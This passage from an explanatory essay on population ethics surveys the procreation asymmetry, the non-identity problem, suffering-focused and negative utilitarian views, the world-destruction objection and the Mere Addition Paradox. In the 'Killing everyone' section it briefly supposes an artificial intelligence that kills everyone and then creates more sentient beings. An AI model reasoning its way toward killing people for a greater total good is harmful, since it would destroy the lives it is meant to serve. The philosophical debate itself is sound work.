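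Common practice fits the asymmetry too. Frick quotes Broome's observation that when we decide how much road safety is worth, we routinely ignore the descendants of the people saved, even though the wellbeing of the people saved is generally small compared with that of all their descendants. Frick notes that Broome, who argued against the neutrality intuition for almost fifteen years, still feels its pull.

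Others feel no such pull. As Thornley says, future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable, and it is natural to think that this counts in their favour. (William MacAskill has defended making happy people on similar lines, and Magnus Vinding has criticised his case.)

Rozas (2021), in *Two Asymmetries in Population and General Normative Ethics*, accepts the intuitions but rejects the person-affecting explanation. He describes a couple who would be slightly worse off if they had a happy child, and most of us think they need not have it. Another couple would be happier with a child whose life would be short and full of suffering, and most of us think they should not have it. If the first couple's interests take priority because their child does not exist yet, the second couple's should too. Rozas concludes that we should give suffering more weight than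 happiness. His objection works against views that ignore merely possible people, but it is weaker against Pummer's view, since the suffering child would exist and could complain.

### The non-identity problem

The best-known difficulty for person-affecting views is Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*, in which an act can seem wrong although it is worse for nobody. Algander's *Asymmetry and Non-Identity* describes a version in which a couple can have a child now or later. If they have a child now, Ann, her life will be barely worth living. If they wait, they will have a different child, Beth, whose life will be well worth living. It seems obvious that they should wait. But if they have Ann, she cannot complain, because she would never have existed if they had waited, and Beth cannot complain because she does not exist.

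The problem is much larger for policy choices. Pummer imagines a plan to cut carbon emissions that would be slightly worse for the eight billion people alive now and much better for the trillions who will live two or more centuries from now. The plan would also change when people conceive their children, and these changes would multiply until nobody born two centuries from now would have existed without it. Without the plan, the people living then would be worse off than the people who would have existed under it, but not worse off than they themselves could have been. If Bostrom is right that significant choices nearly always change who exists, a view that could not handle such cases would offer very little guidance about the far future.

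*Infinite utility* (2021) discusses Parfit's own response, the No Difference View, on which we should judge these choices as if the same people would exist either way. This gives the verdict most people want, but it does not identify anyone who could complain.

Some philosophers, including David Boonin, accept that the couple may have Ann. In *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, Risberg objects that Boonin's argument would also permit them to have a child whose life was not worth living when they could have had a happy child instead.

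### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley divides person-affecting views by their verdict on a choice between creating Amy at welfare level 1 and creating Bobby at level 100. *Narrow* views permit either option, while *wide* views require us to create Bobby.

He tests narrow views by adding an option in which both exist.

| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | never exists |
| Bobby alone | never exists | 100 |
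| Both | 10 | 10 |

If it is still permissible to create Amy alone, we may leave her at a welfare level of 1 when she could have had 10, even though the only side effect of helping her would have been another good life. If it is instead permissible to create both Amy and Bobby, we may reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life, which even the total view forbids.

The remaining possibility is that we must create Bobby alone. But on a narrow view, we were permitted to create Amy alone when creating both was not an option. Adding an impermissible option has therefore made it wrong to create Amy alone. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter told him there was also cherry.

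This is probably the easiest of the three results to defend. Once we can give Amy a better life, leaving her at 1 harms her, which is a relevant change. Thornley answers that it would be odd to protect Amy from this harm by never creating her. He adds that parents expecting twins will have to divide their time and money, so each twin could complain of not getting a larger share. If these complaints count against having the twins and their happiness counts for nothing, it is wrong to have them.

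To test wide views, Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at welfare level 1, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby from existing at level 100. If the levers are tied together, we must pull both or neither, so we are choosing between Amy and Bobby, and on a wide view pulling both is wrong. If they are untied and we decide about Amy first, we may create her, since her life would be good. We may then pull the right lever too, since we never have to create anyone. The result is the same as pulling both levers when they were tied, but it seems that we have done nothing wrong.

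A supporter of a wide view could say that creating Amy obliged us to create Bobby. Thornley asks us to imagine a friend who wants advice about having a child. On this view, we would need to ask about her earlier decisions, perhaps from decades ago. If she once had a child with a worse life than this one would have, she must have this one. If she once declined to have a child who would have been happier, she must not have this one, however wonderful its life would be.

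Thornley grants that past choices may matter when we are carrying out a long-term plan. But Bobby's life would be the same whatever we decided about Amy, and creating him would not affect her. Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. His argument shows that every person-affecting view has an awkward implication. The total view has awkward implications too, and someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion worse than a rule about levers could reasonably keep the asymmetry.

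### Pummer's two kinds of reason

Pummer tries to solve the non-identity problem without holding that the happiness a life would contain can require us to create it. He relies on a distinction from ordinary ethics between reasons that require and reasons that permit. Suppose a boulder is about to crush a stranger and you can stop it only by losing your legs. The stranger's life gives you a *requiring reason* to help, so refusing would be wrong if nothing opposed that reason. The loss of your legs gives you a *permitting reason* not to help, which makes refusing permissible without making helping wrong.

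On Pummer's view, the suffering in a future life gives us a requiring reason not to create that life, while the happiness in it gives us only a permitting reason to create it. If Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, we may create her but need not. If her happiness gave us no permitting reason, it would be wrong to create her, as it would be to create anyone else who would ever suffer.

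One person's happiness can also help to permit another person's suffering, though Pummer thinks it does so less strongly. He suspects that we could permissibly create Zeke as a side effect of creating billions of very happy people, but not as a side effect of creating any number of marginally happy people.

Permitting reasons depend on the alternatives. Suppose we can create nobody, create Amy as just described, or create Bobby with 60 years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's suffering counts against creating her, and she would be no happier than Bobby, so we have no permitting reason to choose her over him. Creating her is wrong, even though it would be permissible if Bobby were not an option. By the same reasoning, continuing high carbon emissions is wrong if the people who would then exist would suffer more than the people who would otherwise exist.

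It does not apply when nobody suffers. If Amy would have 40 years of pure happiness and Bobby 60, Pummer accepts that we may create either. He thinks this seems wrong mainly because we find it hard to imagine a life with no pain, boredom or disappointment.

But many people would still say that we should choose Bobby if both would suffer for six months. Pummer agrees, and adds a principle of *silencing*. Bobby's extra 20 years of happiness weaken the reason his suffering gives us not to create him. The reason against creating Amy keeps its full strength, so we must choose Bobby. To support the principle, Pummer imagines a button that would save Fred from breaking his toe and would also create Amy, with her 60 good years and six bad months. It seems that we should press it, but six months of suffering is worse than a broken toe, so Amy's happiness must have silenced the objection to creating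 her.

Silencing has a strange consequence when combined with the case of pure happiness. If we add one identical headache to both Amy's life and Bobby's, creating Amy changes from permissible to wrong. Silencing also lets future happiness help determine what we are required to do, which is close to what the view was meant to deny.

The view also doesn't clearly escape Thornley's dilemma. In his case with three options and no suffering, Pummer's rules seem to permit only the option with Bobby alone, which leads to the Morgenbesser result. In the two-lever case, if Amy has some suffering, the rules permit pulling each lever considered separately, but not pulling both when they are tied together.

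For the long term, the view gives us strong reasons to tackle climate change and prevent the collapse of civilisation. It gives us no reason to settle space merely to increase total happiness, or to avoid extinction for the sake of future happiness.

### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Many critics think it must do more than that. Nils Holtug asks us to imagine the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. Among the billions of descendants they could have, some would surely be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them and the happiness of the others counts for nothing, it would be better to let humanity die out.

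Mogensen replies that this argument relies on an unstated assumption, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad. Frick calls this the decomposition principle. An argument of Broome's gives supporters of the asymmetry good reason to reject the principle, even though it sounds obvious. The argument compares three outcomes for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
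|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

Unequal is not worse than Alone, because it only adds a good life. Equal is better than Unequal, because the same people exist with more total welfare and no inequality. If Equal were worse than Alone, Unequal would be worse still, so Equal cannot be worse than Alone. But Equal differs from Alone in only two ways: Afryea loses a point, which is bad, and Beom-seok gets a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. Since Equal is not worse overall, the supposedly neutral addition must have cancelled out Afryea's loss.

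This argument also leads to Broome's greedy neutrality, discussed earlier as a problem for critical-range views. It does not use critical levels, so the problem applies to anyone who thinks that adding good lives is neutral. Broome takes it as a reason to give up neutrality. Frick, Nebel and Rabinowicz would instead give up the decomposition principle, which Holtug's argument requires.

Mogensen also gives a case in which one of the new lives is bad.

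| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad, one good | 5 | −1 | 5 |

The last outcome seems better than the middle one, since Csaba gains four points and Beom-seok loses two. The middle one is not worse than Alone, so adding a bad life along with a good one doesn't necessarily make things worse.

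This step depends on how bad the bad life is. It is easy to accept that Csaba's gain outweighs Beom-seok's loss when Beom-seok ends up at −1. If he ended up at −50, many people would deny that any gain to Csaba could make up for it, so they would reject this step. Mogensen has shown that the asymmetry alone does not favour extinction, but someone who also believes that nothing can outweigh torment may still reach Holtug's conclusion.

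Frick later suggested blocking Broome's argument by letting the value of an outcome depend on which alternatives are available. On this view, choosing Unequal is unjust to Beom-seok if we could have chosen Equal, and this injustice makes Unequal worse than Alone when all three are options. Frick can then say that Equal is worse than Alone when those are the only two options. Mogensen answers that the three outcomes might come about naturally, without anyone choosing, and then there are no options for their value to depend on.

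(Holtug's argument also leaves out animals. So does the familiar claim that human extinction would be best according to negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts.)

### Neutrality cancels good things too

None of this makes the asymmetry an argument for survival. Mogensen changes the numbers so that Afryea gains from the arrival of Beom-seok.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
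| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 6 | 1 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 |

Equal is better than Unequal, but it is not better than Alone, because it differs from Alone only by adding a good life, which is neutral. So Unequal can't be better than Alone either. Afryea is happier in Unequal than in Alone, and the only other change is neutral, so this time the neutral change has cancelled out a good one.

A supporter of the asymmetry might look for another reason to value human survival. Frick, for instance, argues that humanity itself has value and that we have reason to preserve it. But survival would also create huge numbers of people, and their neutral lives could cancel that value, just as Beom-seok's life cancels Afryea's gain. The interests of people alive now still give us a reason to prevent a sudden catastrophe, but the asymmetry makes it hard to say that the world would be worse overall if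 humanity came to a gentle end.

### Benatar's case against having children

David Benatar argues that it is always better never to have been born, based on a kind of asymmetry within a single life. If someone never exists, the absence of their pain is good, but the absence of their pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. Existing therefore has disadvantages but no advantages compared with never existing. Since every real life contains some pain, Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

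Even if we accept what Benatar says about pleasure and pain, this conclusion does not follow. He assumes, as Holtug does, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad. Mogensen uses three possibilities for Csaba to show why Benatar should not assume this.

| Possibility | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never born | no life | no life |
| Steady life | 1 | 1 |
| Uneven life | 5 | −1 |

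The steady life contains no suffering, and Benatar says that it is neither a harm nor a benefit. But the uneven life seems better for Csaba than the steady one, since he gains four points early on and loses only two later. If so, the uneven life can't be worse for him than never being born, even though it contains pain. To resist this, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth enduring some pain for greater happiness at another time. Most of us make that trade when we go to the dentist. As with Holtug's argument, the reply is much weaker for lives that contain agony.

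### When we don't know how lives will go

Nobody can be certain that a child will have a good life. Pummer supposes that Amy, if created, would have a 99 per cent chance of 60 happy years without suffering and a 1 per cent chance of six months of suffering without happiness. If we consider each possibility separately, creating her has a 99 per cent chance of being optional and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. It seems we shouldn't take the risk. But every parent takes such a risk, so this reasoning would make nearly all procreation wrong.

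*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) looks for a complete theory that includes the asymmetry and avoids such results. Thomas proposes general principles that reduce any choice under uncertainty to choices with known outcomes, and reduce choices that affect many people to cases with only one person. In Amy's case, Pummer follows him in letting a large chance of happiness permit a small risk of suffering. But Pummer counts the happiness and the suffering separately, whereas Thomas looks at the expected welfare of the whole life.

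Human survival is a similar gamble. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of leading to Flourishing and a 1 per cent chance of leading to Hellish. If we judge each possibility separately, survival might go badly and could never count as an improvement, so extinction looks like the safer choice. If we let the likely happiness offset the risk, survival becomes permissible, but the asymmetry still gives us no duty to bring it about for the sake of the happy people.

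Amy herself could gain or lose from her gamble, but the people in Hellish would probably be different individuals from those in Flourishing. The people in Hellish would have had no chance of a good life, so one group's chance of happiness would have to make it permissible to risk another group's torment. Pummer allows this kind of trade in some cases, but a supporter of the asymmetry need not.

Risk also causes trouble for the view that adding a good life leaves two outcomes incomparable. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness (2024)* proves that this view conflicts with some plausible principles about prospects. In one example, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Ben are created. On the first plan, heads means that only Ann exists and tails means that only Ben does, at welfare level 2.1. On the second, heads means that both exist at level 2 and tails means that neither does. Each of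 them has an even chance of existing on either plan, but the first plan offers both a slightly better life, so it seems better overall. But if adding a good life creates incomparability, one person at 2.1 is neither better nor worse than two people at 2, or than nobody. The first plan is then better even though none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the second plan's. Defenders of this view have to accept that result or deny that a plan is better when it gives everyone a better prospect.

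### The five futures

The verdicts on the five futures depend on whether gains to some people can make up for others' torment. If they can, we can represent the asymmetry as a critical-range view whose range starts at zero and has no upper limit. Adding a good life then raises an outcome's value at some critical levels and lowers it at others, while adding a bad life lowers it at all of them. If no gain can make up for torment, we can first compare the number of tormented lives in each future and apply neutrality only when the numbers are equal. The table assumes that nobody in Crowded is in torment.

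| Pair | Gains can make up for torment | Gains cannot make up for torment |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing and Mixed | Flourishing better | Flourishing better |
| Empty and Hellish | Empty better | Empty better |
| Flourishing and Empty | unranked | unranked |
| Flourishing and Crowded | unranked | unranked |
| Empty and Crowded | unranked | unranked |
| Empty and Mixed | unranked | Empty better |
| Crowded and Mixed | unranked | Crowded better |
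| Flourishing and Hellish | unranked | Flourishing better |
| Crowded and Hellish | unranked | Crowded better |
| Mixed and Hellish | unranked | Mixed better |

The middle column, surprisingly, leaves Flourishing and Hellish unranked. At a critical level of 0 they are worth 1,000 and −500, but at a critical level of 20 they are worth −1,000 and −700. Compared with Hellish, Flourishing lacks the ten tormented lives, which is good, and adds a hundred happy ones, which is neutral. The neutral change cancels the good one. We could avoid this by ending the range at 10, but then a life at +11 would be worth creating for its own sake, and the asymmetry would no longer hold for the best lives.

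Pummer's view is about acts, so it need not rank these futures. Choosing Hellish over Flourishing would be wrong, because Hellish's suffering counts against it and it contains no happiness to permit that suffering. Choosing Mixed over Flourishing would also be wrong. As far as future lives are concerned, choosing Empty is always permissible. Whether we may choose Mixed over Empty depends on whether a hundred very happy people are enough to permit one life like Zeke's, and Pummer doesn't say how many it takes.

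## Views that give priority to reducing suffering

The procreation asymmetry treats suffering and happiness differently only when we decide whom to create. Someone who accepts it can still think that making existing people happier matters as much as relieving their pain. Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering in existing lives too. These views differ on whether happiness has value of its own and, if so, how much suffering it can outweigh.

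### Four rules

Let H be the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering, both written as positive numbers. The total view ranks outcomes by H − S.

*Negative utilitarianism* counts only suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) states it as the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would lead to less suffering.

*Weighted views* rank outcomes by H − wS, where w is greater than 1. If w is 3, three units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering. Enough happiness can still make up for any amount of suffering.

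On *threshold views*, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. The better outcome is the one with less suffering beyond a certain depth, and we compare H − S only to break a tie. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes these views from a stricter one, on which no amount of happiness can make up for even a pinprick.

*Minimalist axiologies* define a better outcome as one with less of what is bad, which Teo Ajantaival sums up in *Minimalist Axiologies Series* as "the less this, the better". On these views, happiness is valuable only when it prevents or relieves something bad. A minimalist who counts only suffering as bad ranks outcomes as a negative utilitarian does, but other minimalists may also count violence or frustrated preferences as bad in themselves.

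To apply these rules to the five futures, suppose that the lives at +10 and +1 contain only happiness and the lives at −50 contain only suffering.

| View | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Negative utilitarianism, or a minimalist view on which only suffering is bad | Flourishing, Crowded and Empty (equal), Mixed, Hellish |
| Weighted view with w below 20 | Crowded, Flourishing, Mixed, Empty, Hellish |
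| Weighted view with w above 20 | Crowded, Flourishing, Empty, Mixed, Hellish |
| Threshold view, if a life at −50 is beyond the threshold | Crowded, Flourishing, Empty, Mixed, Hellish |

On a weighted view, Mixed is worth 1,000 − 50w, so it is better than Empty only if w is below 20. If Mixed had 1,000 happy lives instead of 100, it would be better than Empty for any w below 200. On the threshold view, no number of happy lives would make Mixed better than Empty. On a view that counts only suffering, no future can be better than Empty, although one without suffering can be equally good. Weighted and threshold views also imply the Repugnant Conclusion, since they rank Crowded above Flourishing.

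The order changes if happy lives contain some suffering, as real ones do. Suppose each life at +10 consists of 12 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and each life at +1 consists of 2 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. Flourishing then contains 200 units of suffering, Hellish 500 and Crowded 2,000. Negative utilitarianism ranks Crowded below Hellish, because the mild suffering of 2,000 people adds up to more than the suffering in ten lives of torment. A threshold view avoids this result if none of the mild suffering is severe enough to pass the threshold. On a weighted view, even Flourishing is now better than Empty only if w is below 6.

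### Why suffering might come first

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a remark by the philosopher Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought that we have a direct moral reason to help people who are suffering, but no similar reason to make a man happier when he is already doing well. He also objected to treating pain as a negative amount of pleasure, and especially to balancing one person's pain against another's pleasure.

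Ord points out that one of Popper's two people is both suffering and worse off than the other. To separate the two factors, Ord asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person some minor suffering or give happiness to a person whose life is wretched. Anyone who would help the wretched person may really be a *prioritarian*, who thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The test is fair, but it uses minor suffering, which has no special priority on a threshold view.

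In 1958 R. N. Smart named Popper's principle "negative utilitarianism" and objected that it would require us to destroy the world. According to Ord, Popper granted that this would follow if the principle were a criterion of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputes this account in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, noting that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and listed it among "the most important principles of humanitarian and equalitarian ethics". Vinding and Ord agree that Popper was no utilitarian. If Vinding is right about the rest, Popper rejected the theory Smart attributed to him, but not the idea that suffering is more urgent than happiness.

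Ord also wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson replies with a list that includes J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf, who thinks population choices should aim to minimise suffering and deprivation. Some people on the list hold milder or mixed views. Watkins, for example, thought some things were bad even if they involved no suffering.

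Another argument is that nobody misses the happiness of a person who never exists. Vinding writes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that when he was a classical utilitarian, he thought the absence of sentient life tragic, mostly because he wanted to be consistent. He reasoned that death is bad and results in less happy life, so failing to create a happy person, which has the same result, should be just as tragic. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering, frustrated wishes and unfinished projects it involves, none of which applies to someone we never create. He adds that losing consciousness is not bad in itself, since we do it every night.

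This makes Vinding's views about death and creation consistent, but it conflicts with what many people think, which is that a painless death is bad mainly because the person would have gone on to enjoy life. On his account, that lost enjoyment does not contribute to making the death bad.

Some writers go further and claim that contentment lacks nothing, so adding pleasure would not improve it. Lukas Gloor calls one such view *tranquilism*. As Vinding describes it, an experience goes well to the extent that it is free of suffering. On this view, a person resting quietly who wants nothing else is doing as well as someone in ecstasy. Vinding finds similar ideas in Buddhism and Epicurus.

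Knutsson thinks that no experience is ever above neutral. At a spa he might call his experience pleasant, but he would mean only that it contained less discomfort than usual. He reports that even after major accomplishments he has mainly felt relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next. When people describe their lives differently, he thinks they are labeling their experiences differently, and he doesn't accuse them of misremembering. He is unsure what more he could say to persuade them. His argument therefore has little force for anyone who is confident of having felt joy.

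Vinding also discusses Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, about a city whose people live wonderful lives on condition that one child stays locked in a filthy basement. Some citizens cannot accept this and leave. The city resembles Mixed, and the story seems to support ranking Mixed below Empty. But Ord suggests that utopias built on the forced suffering of innocent people disturb us because of how the victims are used. We would still object if the utopia contained less suffering overall than the alternative, and a view that only counts suffering can't explain that objection. In Mixed, nobody's happiness depends on the wretched life, so our reaction to Omelas may be weak evidence about Mixed.

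### Killing everyone

R. N. Smart raised the best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, which is that if someone could painlessly kill every sentient being, the theory implies that doing so would be right, because no other act would lead to less suffering. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, called a person who would do this a benevolent world exploder. Ord adds that the killing need not be painless, because it would involve little suffering compared with everyday life in the world. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem in 1955 for his own theory, on which no good can counterbalance certain evils.

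Knutsson replies that anyone who prefers the total view faces a parallel case. In a paradise where nobody suffers, someone could painlessly kill all the inhabitants and replace them with slightly happier beings. If the inhabitants would enjoy another 1,000 units of happiness and their replacements would enjoy 1,001, a utilitarian who follows the total view must approve of the killing. Dale Jamieson described a similar objection in 1984, but Knutsson says that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, though they still cite Smart's.

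In some cases, only the total view favours killing and replacing everyone. Suppose the present population would have 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, while its replacements would have 5,000 of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. Replacing everyone would raise total happiness minus suffering from 900 to 4,000. A negative utilitarian would forbid it because it would lead to ten times as much suffering.

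Supporters of the total view might say that such a replacement is unlikely to be the best option in practice. Knutsson points out that a negative utilitarian can say the same about destroying the world. If humans died out, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. Another civilisation might evolve and spread through space. An artificial intelligence that killed everyone might then create far more sentient beings. Knutsson argues only that it isn't obvious which kind of killing is more likely to become the best option.

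Utilitarians of both kinds could also say that a good person should develop a character that rules out mass killing, because people who calculate in every case usually do more harm. Knutsson finds this defence inadequate because, even if such a character is best for most people, killing everyone could still be right by either theory's own standard.

He also argues that killing to create extra happiness is worse than killing to prevent suffering. We accept that a police officer may shoot someone about to commit murder, or that a vet may put down an animal in pain. But these cases are not close to the world exploder's, because the officer shoots the attacker and the vet acts for the animal's own sake, whereas the world exploder would kill billions of people who threaten nobody and want to live.

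Knutsson's parallel undermines Smart's objection as a reason to choose the total view over negative utilitarianism. But someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong in either case can reject both theories.

### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

Someone can also reject both theories and keep a suffering-focused axiology. In his reply to Ord for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding says that people have often combined priority for reducing suffering with other values that forbid destroying the world, citing Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld as examples. Ranking Empty above Mixed does not permit us to kill everyone in Mixed, just as ranking five survivors above one does not permit us to kill one person to save five. Ajantaival likewise separates minimalist views about value from minimalist views about how to act.

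Other writers give practical reasons against violence. Brian Tomasik argues that people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate with people who have different values. Vinding thinks that murder would usually make things worse even by a negative utilitarian's standards, because victims may experience terror and because many people prevent more suffering than they endure. These are good reasons to expect violence to backfire, but they would not apply if someone could be certain of success.

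A third response is to change what counts as bad. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) replaces the usual focus on pleasure and pain with a theory of needs so that negative utilitarianism will not require us to end all sentient life. In *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, Vinding shows that a minimalist can count premature death as bad even if it is painless.

Counting deaths is not enough to block Smart's conclusion, because future people die too. Suppose 10¹⁴ people will live after us and one in a hundred will die prematurely. That makes a trillion premature deaths, more than a hundred times as many as if someone killed all eight billion people alive today. If we try to minimise such deaths, exploding the world still gives the lower total. A moral rule against killing avoids this conclusion, because it applies to what we do ourselves and doesn't require us to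 minimise killing or death overall.

Ord thinks negative utilitarianism also gives the wrong answer about ordinary deaths. He argues that, leaving aside effects on other people, it implies that your mother's death is about as good as freeing the rest of her life from all suffering, and that the best health system may be the one that saves the fewest lives. Vinding answers that the theory makes an early death less bad, not good. He adds that classical utilitarianism has worse implications, since it would favour torturing and killing your mother if this somehow created enough happiness in isolated minds.

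The distinction between "good" and "less bad" hardly helps, because the theory recommends the same choice either way. Vinding makes a better point when he says that a person's life may prevent more suffering than it contains. But the case against letting someone die then depends on how useful they are to others, and most of us think we should also save a hermit who helps no one.

### Bliss, pinpricks and torture

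In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that many objections to the theory have counterparts against classical utilitarianism, and looks for one that does not. He asks us to choose between two outcomes in which the same people live equally long. In one, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person suffers a century of torture and everyone else has a century with neither pleasure nor pain.

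If a century of torture contains as much suffering as ten billion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian must choose the torture over a blissful outcome in which more than ten billion people each suffer one pinprick. Yet the blissful outcome seems far better for everyone. It is also more equal, contains no torture, and leaves the worst-off much better off.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding points out that a threshold view favours the blissful outcome, because no number of pinpricks can be as bad as torture. He also thinks the example seems so terrible mainly because it adds up pinpricks until they outweigh torture, which classical utilitarians do as well. If we replace the century of bliss with a century of neutral experience, they too must prefer one person's torture to enough pinpricks.

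He then offers an example of his own, again with a very large population:

- Everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain.
- One person endures a century of torture. Everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains and fifty years of equally intense tiny pleasures, followed by two more tiny pleasures.

A classical utilitarian must choose the torture, since each of the other people has pleasures that slightly outweigh their pains. Gustafsson replies that if the tiny pleasures don't seem to make up for the tiny pains, we are probably imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding objects that this assumes pleasure can make up for pain at all, which is the point in dispute.

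By a classical utilitarian's measure, Vinding's outcome harms one person terribly to benefit many others slightly. Gustafsson's torture outcome, by contrast, seems to benefit nobody, since the others lose a century of bliss and are spared only a pinprick. They gain from this only if a painless life without joy is better than a blissful life with one pinprick, as Vinding notes Epicureans and many Buddhists would say it is. Gustafsson's objection is therefore strong against a negative utilitarian who thinks that happiness is good for people, but weaker against someone who thinks that joy would not improve a contented life.

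Vinding considers another of his examples stronger. In it, the choice is between a neutral century for everyone and an outcome in which one person is tortured for a century while everyone else gets fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, classical utilitarianism favours the second outcome, in which everyone is tortured. Most people would surely refuse such a life. In an informal survey that Vinding cites, about 45 per cent of 99 people said they would not endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. A classical utilitarian could reply that if people would refuse, the pleasure is not as good as the torture is bad. This would protect the theory, but it might mean that no pleasure is intense enough to match torture.

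Gustafsson raises a separate objection to threshold views by comparing two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of bliss, after which one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the second, everyone spends a century in pain just below that level. A threshold view favours the second outcome, although its worst pain is only slightly milder.

Vinding replies that we could place the threshold where discomfort turns into real pain, so that the choice is between a moment of real pain and a century of mild discomfort. He also thinks a sharp break there is no stranger than the one at neutral, where most theories treat a barely noticeable pain as worse than any number of neutral experiences. But this threshold is so low that avoiding a single toothache would take priority over any amount of happiness, and someone who reserves that priority for torture cannot use it.

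His other reply is that extreme suffering could be worse than any amount of mild suffering even if there is no exact point between them where the priority begins. Ord argues that this would require an implausible jump somewhere along a gradual sequence of pains. Both this dispute and Mogensen's argument for a threshold depend on whether enough mild suffering can ever be worse than extreme suffering.

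### Is more weight on suffering bad for people?

To argue against ignoring happiness, Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its happiness. Its people will be left with only the mildest pleasures. A negative utilitarian who gives happiness no weight would have no reason to prevent this. If happiness counts only to break ties, we would even have to cause the loss to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn. Ord calls both views "devastatingly callous".

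Vinding thinks Ord's example misleads us by starting in the utopia. We naturally picture people who miss what they have lost, though in the example nobody is disappointed. He suggests imagining that no world exists yet and that we can create either a blissful one or one whose inhabitants are perfectly untroubled. It is then much harder to call the second choice callous. But many people would still create the blissful world, so the wording of the example cannot fully explain our reaction.

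Weighted views avoid these results because they give happiness some value. Ord objects that it is unclear what giving suffering more weight means. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so the claim that one unit of suffering matters as much as two of happiness could mean almost anything. He thinks the only sensible unit is how much each contributes to a person's wellbeing.

But then a weighted view can conflict with everyone's interests. Suppose each person would accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, with both measured by their effect on wellbeing. Each would be better off by 5. If w is 3, the exchange is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the view implies that we should prevent it even though it benefits everyone.

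Vinding replies that we could measure happiness and suffering by how intense they feel. On a weighted view, suffering would then be worse for a person than equally intense happiness is good for them, so the view would not oppose exchanges that benefit people. He also notes that classical utilitarians need a common scale just as much. Benthamite, another critic of Ord, proposes a physical unit based on the happiest brain we could make from a given number of particles. This unit is definite, but it is hard to see why the number of particles should matter morally.

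Measuring by intensity answers Ord's charge of incoherence. But if the extra weight belongs in the measure of a person's wellbeing, we can then simply add up wellbeing, as on the total view. In the five futures, −50 already measures how bad the wretched life is for the person living it, so no further weight applies. Mixed is then worth 950, which makes it better than Empty. A weighted view can rank Mixed below Empty only by giving suffering extra weight beyond how bad it is for the sufferer, and it must then sometimes oppose exchanges that would leave everyone better off.

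## Why every theory has unwelcome conclusions

Each family of views has implications that most people would rather avoid, because several principles that look harmless on their own cannot all be true. Derek Parfit described the best-known conflict of this kind in 1984, and Gustaf Arrhenius later gave a series of proofs that such principles are incompatible.

### The Mere Addition Paradox

Population A has 100 people, each with a welfare of +10. A+ has the same 100 people at +10 and another 100 at +5. In B, all 200 people have a welfare of +8.

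In Huemer's variant, A+ also makes the original people slightly happier. In the version here, A+ only adds good lives, so it seems no worse than A. B seems better than A+ for the same reasons as in Huemer's variant, with a total of 1,600 against 1,500. It follows that B is not worse than A, because if A were better than B, it would also be better than A+.

This result is mild, because lives at +8 are still very good. But we can repeat the argument from B, or go straight to Crowded. Let A be Flourishing, and add 1,900 people at +0.5 to make A+. Then put everyone at +1, which raises the total from 1,950 to 2,000 and gives us Crowded. Anyone who thinks Flourishing is better than Crowded must therefore reject one of the steps.

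| View | A (Flourishing) | A+ | B (Crowded) | Step rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,950 | 2,000 | Neither |
| Critical level of 2 | 800 | −2,050 | −2,000 | A to A+ |
| Average | 10 | 0.975 | 1 | A to A+ |
| Variable-value, with the earlier formula | 500 | 92.9 | 95.2 | A to A+ |
| Critical range from 0 to 2 | 800 to 1,000 | −2,050 to 1,950 | −2,000 to 2,000 | Neither |
| Lexical | (1,000, 0) | (1,000, 950) | (0, 2,000) | A+ to B |

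A critical level of 2 doesn't block the gentler version of the argument, because the newcomers' welfare is +5. On this view, adding people makes an outcome worse only if their welfare is below 2.

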